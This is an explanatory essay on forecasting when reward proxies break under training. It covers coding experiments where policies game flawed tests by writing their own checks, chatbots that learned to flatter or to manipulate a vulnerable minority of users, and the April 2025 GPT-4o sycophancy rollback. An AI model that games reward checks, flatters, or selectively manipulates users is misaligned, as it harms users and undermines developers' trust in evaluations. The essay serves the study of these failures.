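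Two runs with the same recipe can also learn different habits by chance. Even if five independent trials all come out clean, the probability that any one run learns the harmful habit could be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Judges who read thousands of replies from a single run learn much less about the next run than about that one.

A trial that finds harm is easier to interpret than one that finds none, because the developer can show the harmful replies to clinicians, who can recognize bad advice without relying on the simulated users. The developer would still not know whether real users would reward such replies.

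The developer can check how informative a clean result is by running the same trial on a proxy that ought to fail. For example, they could make 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement, as Williams and colleagues did, without telling the judges. If the judges find nothing wrong with the resulting policy, their approval of the real proxy is very weak evidence that it works.

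## How well do reward-model scores and small runs forecast a full training run?

Before running any trial, developers usually test the reward model on pairs of replies it didn't see in training and count how often it gives the higher score to the reply people preferred. This rate is its accuracy, and public benchmarks rank reward models by it. If accuracy predicted what a policy would learn, developers could screen proxies without training a policy.

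### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Accuracy would be all a developer needed if a proxy score were simply true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out how much of any gain in the score would then be real. Their formula simplifies to

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

An accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that about nine tenths is.

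To test how well accuracy predicts optimization results, the researchers trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the measure of true quality and used the other nine as proxies. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Under heavy selection, the true score barely fell when one reward model was the measure of true quality, but it fell for nearly every proxy when another was.

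This set-up probably flatters accuracy, because randomly flipped labels resemble random noise. Real wellbeing proxies also differ in what they measure.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks replies, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores across the policy's own replies. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

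In one experiment, the team compressed the scores of a reward model that represented true quality, without changing their order. The compressed model was still perfectly accurate, but a policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. Across six reward models, true improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

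Slow learning can make a bad proxy look safe. Suppose a mood predictor gives abusive replies a 2 and nearly all ordinary replies about a 7. Because ordinary replies score so similarly, the policy might hardly change in a short trial, and the trial might find no harm for that reason alone. Developers should therefore report how far the proxy score rose with the judges' verdict. They should also run the trial on the policy they plan to train, since Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

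### Errors that a short run never reaches

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, take this further by asking which of a reward model's mistakes affect training. In their simplest case, every reply has its own adjustable weight, and training changes that weight at a rate of

probability of the reply × (its proxy score − the policy's average score).

In Gans's three-reply example, the average proxy score starts at 0.552. The steady reply gets a push of 0.49 × 0.068 = 0.033, while the promise gets 0.02 × 0.088 = 0.002. The promise has the highest score, but the policy produces it so rarely that training at first favours the steady reply. By the time the tip list has fallen from 49% of replies to 5%, average quality has risen from 0.74 to about 0.88 and the promise has fallen below 1%. With no KL penalty, the promise still eventually becomes the most common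 reply, but by my calculation that takes well over a hundred times as much training.

A short training trial on this proxy would look excellent, but best-of-100 would pick the promise 87% of the time and expose the problem immediately. Both kinds of trial are therefore worth running, even though best-of-n may find a failure that training would reach only long after the planned run ends. Real language models share weights between replies, so the timing of the failure will differ from this example.

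Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust the accuracy measure. The adjusted measure ignores a wrong ranking if the reply people rejected still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to favour that reply. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

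### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

When a model judge explains its choices, the explanations offer another clue about how training on that judge will turn out. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judge may learn to write bullet points.

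The researchers compared two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose during training with both judges, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge used to train the collapsed policy gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge.

Across all the judges tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' performance, while a stricter score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures depend heavily on the one judge that failed. Among the other six, the published results on the first benchmark give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Accuracy therefore ranked those six fairly well but did not flag the failed judge, which a developer would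 most need to catch.

Checking the reasons given for a score could help with a rubric judge, though here another model wrote the reference reasons and did the checking. It can't help with thumbs-ups or mood ratings, which come without reasons.

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how well reward-model benchmarks predict policy quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that its vulnerability to exploitation matters more. Training against the paper's smaller reward model tended to raise scores by making replies longer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, claims a much stronger link to policy quality than its predecessors, for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

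### Simulating a training run

A reward-model score is a single number measured before training has changed the policy. *SimHack* uses small runs to learn how a policy's behaviour changes during training, and from this it forecasts onset, the step at which exploiting the score becomes dominant.

The main experiments use 992 programming problems with a deliberate flaw. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but doesn't show the function. A model can write its own version, and gets full reward if its code passes either the proper tests or its own. The forecast has four steps.

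1. **Label the starting policy's answers.** The researchers draw 1,024 answers to each problem and label each one as correct, exploiting or other. To detect exploitation, a program checks, among other things, whether the model's own tests accept an empty solution or reject a known correct one.
2. **Run a few small trainings.** They train a small model several times and record the labels at every step.
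3. **Learn how the shares change.** For each problem, the simulator stores the shares of the three behaviours. It learns how a batch of answers changes those shares, including how an exploit rewarded on one problem spreads to others.
4. **Simulate the new recipe.** Starting from the larger model's own shares, the simulator draws imaginary answers, updates the shares and repeats. A hundred simulated runs give a range of onset times.

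In simplified form, the update is

new shares ∝ α × old shares + β,

rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Both α and β depend on the batch of answers just drawn. The first strengthens or weakens existing habits, and the second adds new tendencies.

Drawing answers at random matters because it affects whether a rare exploit turns up early. A larger batch is more likely to include the exploit, and in the real runs, drawing more answers per problem could lead to earlier onset.

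### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one recipe. They then forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight unseen recipes that varied the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. For comparison, they trained the larger model ten times on each recipe and used five of those runs to predict the other five.

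| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss when forecasting the earliest fifth of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator can predict onset better than five real runs of the same recipe, because onset varies by chance and five runs give only a rough estimate of the median. Its advantage almost disappears for the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to someone choosing a safe stopping point.

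The average error also includes one recipe with a low learning rate, on which both methods had zero error. That was probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the final step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, with individual errors from 8% to 19%. The rank correlation of 0.85 is less certain, because with only eight recipes its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.97.

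The starting rate of exploitation did not determine onset, since one policy that exploited the tests more often at the start reached onset later than another that did so less. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly attributes exploitation to training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards. A tail audit of the starting policy can therefore find an exploit without showing how soon it will become dominant.

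The researchers also used the forecasts to pick four ways of ordering the problems, then trained on those and on four ordinary orderings. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orderings than with the ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. The method therefore saves computing time only if a developer is comparing at least three recipes or planning a run that needs many more GPU-hours.

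These forecasts all concern a flaw that was already present in the small runs. The team tested a second flaw, in which models memorize example answers, by refitting the simulator to runs with that flaw. The results are good evidence that small runs can be used to predict when a known exploit will take over, but they don't show that a simulator fitted to one proxy can predict how a different proxy will fail.

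### Warnings that arrive during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for a warning during the training run itself by measuring a capability they call PRIME. At intervals, they show a coding model a fixed set of solutions that pass flawed tests but fail the proper ones. They ask the model whether each solution is correct, whether the flawed tests will accept it and how it gets past them. Two other models grade the answers, and the PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers earn at least 4 out of 5.

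In the main model, which had 14 billion parameters, the score crossed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained exploitation, defined as at least 25% of answers in two consecutive checks, began near step 164. The score also helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current rate showed. Among checkpoints that exploited the tests less than 5% of the time, those with low scores had an exploitation rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores had a rate of 37%.

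This warning comes about three quarters of the way to the failure, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start a run. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events. However, the probes examine what the policy has learned in this particular run, while a simulator can give only a range of likely onsets. A developer could try the probes on checkpoints from a small trial, looking for an exploit that the policy has learned but seldom uses. That would give the warning before the full run, but Beigi and colleagues did not test this approach.

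Their follow-up experiment gives reason to be cautious about short repairs. When they switched an exploiting model to the proper tests, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The probes would be harder to use for wellbeing because they depend on the policy's ability to identify a bad answer. The policies trained by Williams and colleagues usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. A policy that does this would fail the first question and get a low PRIME score while doing harm.

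### What a wellbeing version would need

The coding experiments provide four things that are missing or much weaker for wellbeing.

| Requirement | Coding experiments | Wellbeing proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A known exploit | The researchers built the flaw | Flattery is one candidate, but training may find others |
| A reliable detector | A program runs the code and the tests | A person or model has to interpret the reply |
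| A shared pool of prompts | Every run draws on the same problems | Users write their own messages and react to earlier replies |
| Fast ground truth | The full tests run during training | Outcomes arrive months later, for a person and not for a reply |

A developer could still copy most of the procedure. They would collect a fixed set of opening messages, sample replies from the starting policy and label each as helpful, score-raising but unhelpful, or other. They would then do ten small training runs that optimize against the proxy, using simulated users for later turns, and label every reply during training. They could fit the simulator to those labels and use it to forecast when a larger model would start giving score-raising but unhelpful replies.

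The labelling would fail first, because ten runs would produce far too many answers for clinicians to read. At the default settings, a coding run produces 256 answers per step, and the small model's runs averaged about 240 steps, so ten such runs would produce roughly 600,000 answers. A model judge would have to label nearly all of them.

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's replies are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 5.9% of all replies, and about 85% of those will be harmless. The simulator would start from a harm rate nearly six times too high and learn largely from the judge's mistakes.

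It would be worse if the judge consistently missed some kinds of harm. If it caught only 40% of harmful replies, the recorded rate could never reach the 50% that defines onset, even if every reply were harmful. The small runs would look safe, and the simulator would learn to predict that larger runs will be safe too. Clinicians could check a sample of the labels, but this would not catch harm that builds up over weeks.

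A narrower forecast might be feasible. The developer could write opening messages that contain known factual mistakes and label whether each reply corrects or endorses the mistake. These labels are much easier to check, so the developer could use small runs to estimate when the model will start endorsing mistakes more often than it corrects them. Nobody has tested this yet, and the developer would still need later outcomes to learn how much these endorsements harm users.

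## Did anything give warning of the failures of deployed chatbots?

In the coding experiments, researchers planted the flaw and knew what failure would look like. Developers of deployed chatbots don't have that advantage, and they seldom publish what they knew before a model went wrong. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is unusually well documented because OpenAI described its checks and its decision to launch in some detail.

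### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

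Two changes can be safe separately and harmful together. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply and the thumbs-up signal adds 2.

| Training set-up | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −1 |
| Thumbs-up signal gets a quarter of the weight | 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25 |
| Another change halves the primary signal's penalty | −0.5 |
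| Both changes | 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 2 = +0.125 |

Training discourages flattery in the first three rows and rewards it in the last. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the ratings had, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. In a newsletter post about the episode, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and that this model was probably too easy to over-optimize.

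Before launch, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The offline tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it, and the experts' testing didn't explicitly cover it. The company launched the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

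The A/B test was a weak check for this kind of failure because it partly measured the same signal OpenAI had just trained on. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people would have done well.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

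Neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes data on how users fared, and a few days would have been too short to measure wellbeing over months. The episode is therefore evidence that training changed the model's behaviour in ways OpenAI considered bad for users, but not that users' wellbeing fell. Lambert wonders whether the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

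### What OpenAI changed and what it measures now

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its fuller account of 2 May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the metrics looked good.

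By August, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, according to its post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The post doesn't describe those measures, but it says OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which the company takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is doubtful for personal conversations, since some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

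Making a model less agreeable can look like a failure at first. OpenAI's GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the model's release. The share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%, and some users wrote as if they had lost someone. Reddit posters are not typical users, and their distress may have been real harm. But a developer who judged the change by immediate reactions would have been inclined to bring the flattery back.

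OpenAI has since published more about emotional reliance, its term for patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April.

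OpenAI tests new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind and uses other models to grade whether each reply follows its policy. According to its technical addendum, the share of replies that followed the policy rose from 51% for the August version of GPT-5 to 98% for the October version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with the October version giving 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model. The two results aren't directly comparable because they use different baselines. Still, OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its models and to track their performance, so part of the rise in the automated score may come from the model learning the guides.

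The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they marked half of the replies as undesired, their agreement after correcting for chance was only about 0.42 to 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Emotional reliance is now part of OpenAI's standard tests for new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists it as one of six categories in the tests for users under 18 and reports that Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests could well have caught some of what went wrong in April 2025, but they grade replies, so they are also wellbeing proxies.

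### What the four methods could have shown

Any judgement about what would have caught the GPT-4o failure is made in hindsight. We know to look for flattery, whereas OpenAI's testers were looking for anything that might be wrong.

A noise estimate would probably have given no warning. A single thumbs-up is very noisy, but ChatGPT had enough users to average most of the noise away, and agreeable replies would still have come out ahead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains its social chatbots, shows that noise can hide what a reward model has learned. On labels from one annotator per pair, the model's accuracy was 59% both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%. The improvement showed that the model had learned something about the annotators' preferences, but not whether those preferences were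 good for users.

A tail audit had a better chance of giving warning, because flattery is often visible in a single reply. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbots typically gave thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery, thanks and good wishes are common. A model trained to predict those thumbs-ups therefore tended to reward flattery. An audit of OpenAI's thumbs-up signal might have found the same tendency if the judges were looking for it. But it wouldn't have shown how much flattery would remain once OpenAI combined that signal with others.

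A test against later outcomes would have had to begin months earlier, on older versions of the chatbot. Such tests are feasible. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group was less lonely afterwards (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). That group also saw more people in person, although 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity.

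The difference between two versions of GPT-4o would be much smaller than the difference between using AI and giving it up, so a trial comparing the versions might have found no effect on wellbeing, as Kirk and colleagues did for warmth. OpenAI could have taken this result as grounds to launch. It would have been more useful to conclude that the new version earned more thumbs-ups without measurably improving its users' wellbeing.

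Trial optimization probably had the best chance of showing what the thumbs-up signal rewards. A developer could try several weights on the signal, including some higher than planned. But the trial would have to include the update's other changes. In the invented example, flattery increases the total reward only when the thumbs-up signal has more than a third of the weight, so a quarter would seem safe in a trial of that signal alone. With the other change included, the threshold falls to a fifth.

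A trial can also mislead a developer about why a behavior increased. In one of Meta's experiments, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

OpenAI had the fully trained model for some time before launch, so it didn't strictly need a trial run. An ordinary sycophancy test on that model, with a rule that a bad result would stop the launch, might have been enough.

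### How specific was the earlier research?

Researchers had described sycophancy in language models well before the update. Lambert says people usually treat *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* as the seminal paper. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

The closest warning came from Williams and colleagues, who found in 2024 that chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs learned to manipulate users. They identified the right kind of signal and the direction in which it would fail. A developer who had read their paper would have had good reason to test for harm before adding real thumbs-ups to training.

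The paper didn't predict that a particular product would fail, or how much weight on user ratings would cause a failure. Its experiments mainly optimized simulated ratings, while OpenAI mixed real ratings with other signals. In the paper's most striking result, models learned to single out a gullible minority of users and behave well with everyone else, which would be hard to notice. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, was so openly flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It is unknown whether the update also treated vulnerable users differently.

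John Schulman, who co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, offered a simpler warning sign in a comment that Lambert quotes. He thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. This is always the case with thumbs-up ratings, and a developer can see that without running an experiment.

### Chatbots trained for engagement

Two companies that train social chatbots to keep people talking have published unusually detailed accounts of that training. The first is Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training small reward models to predict how users would respond to a message. For each reply, the chatbot generated four candidates and sent the one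 the reward model scored highest (best-of-4 selection). The table shows how three reward models changed new users' behaviour over 30 days, compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

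Conversation length was a poor guide to retention, even though none of the effects changed sign. A developer choosing between the first two reward models by length would have picked the one with half the other's gain in returning users. The absence of sign changes fits the platforms' experience that reversals are uncommon.

The gain in retention kept growing over the 30 days, but Irvine and colleagues didn't test whether the people who returned still enjoyed the chatbot as much.

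Their experiments measured conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and retention, but didn't measure wellbeing or test safeguards. The researchers considered engagement and entertainment the most important goals for a social chatbot, so the system succeeded by their own standard. If we treat retention as a stand-in for wellbeing, we can't tell from the results whether it stopped tracking wellbeing under optimization.

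Meta's account covers 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training signal came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each of the eight versions it released after the public launch. The tests measured how often people used the characters and how much active users engaged with them. Seven of the eight raised both measures.

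Version 12 was the exception, with engagement among active users falling by 2.9%. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it had scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Meta's offline checks include win rates like these, so Meta could probably have seen the warning before the A/B test.

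Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized, and they set a 65% limit on later win rates. The next three versions stayed below it, and engagement rose again. That is encouraging, but the team chose the limit after seeing the failure, and it has not yet been tested on another one.

Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 identified the preferred reply in only 51% of interactive comparisons from late December, barely better than chance. A developer who validates a proxy on old conversations may need to validate it again before each training run.

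Unlike Chai's paper, Meta's describes safeguards at length. Classifiers screen characters, messages and replies, and a new model has to pass automated safety tests and withstand testers' attempts to make it misbehave. The team also used thumbs-up predictors to help choose training examples, but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning, partly because of the flattery problem.

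These precautions address unsafe content and over-optimization. Nie and colleagues describe the conversations as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but none of the metrics they list measures how users fare. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. They count this as an improvement, but judging by sentiment scores alone, it could equally be a sign of growing flattery.

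### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if the forecaster records in advance which proxy will break, on which model, under how much optimization pressure and by what date. They also have to say how they will measure the outcome and how likely they think the failure is.

None of the warnings above was a dated forecast that a named wellbeing proxy would fail. Williams and colleagues described a general danger, OpenAI's testers didn't identify the failure, and Meta set its limit afterwards.

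OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. Lambert writes that odd-seeming models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. If testers feel uneasy about half of all launches, their unease about this one is weak evidence of a problem.

To see why false alarms matter, suppose 10 of 50 proxies will break under a planned training run, and a test flags 8 of those 10 but also 8 of the 40 sound ones. Half of the proxies it flags are sound.

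| | Will break | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The test catches 80% of the failures and clears 80% of the sound proxies, but half of its alarms are false. If only 5 of the 50 proxies broke, it would flag 4 of them and 9 sound ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false. OpenAI makes the same point about detecting rare kinds of distress, where even an accurate system may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

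Whether a test with that many false alarms is worth using depends on what the developer does with the flagged proxies. Abandoning them all would mean losing 8 sound ones. If the developer instead runs a longer trial of each flagged proxy against later outcomes, they need 16 trials rather than 50 and still examine 8 of the 10 failures. The two failures that the test missed would go ahead without a trial.

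Forecasters can also give probabilities, and the Brier score is a common way to grade them. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability that the proxy breaks and o is 1 if it breaks and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

| Forecast for the 50 proxies | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20% for every proxy | 0.160 |
| 50% if flagged, 6% if not | 0.118 |
| 100% if flagged, 0% if not | 0.200 |

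The last two forecasters use the same test results, but the one who treats every flag as certain does worse than a forecaster who ignores the test and predicts the average failure rate for every proxy.

Even a record of 50 scored proxies would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a test caught 8 out of 10 failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. To build such a record, developers would have to publish forecasts for proxies they expect to hold up and for those they distrust, then measure wellbeing in both cases.
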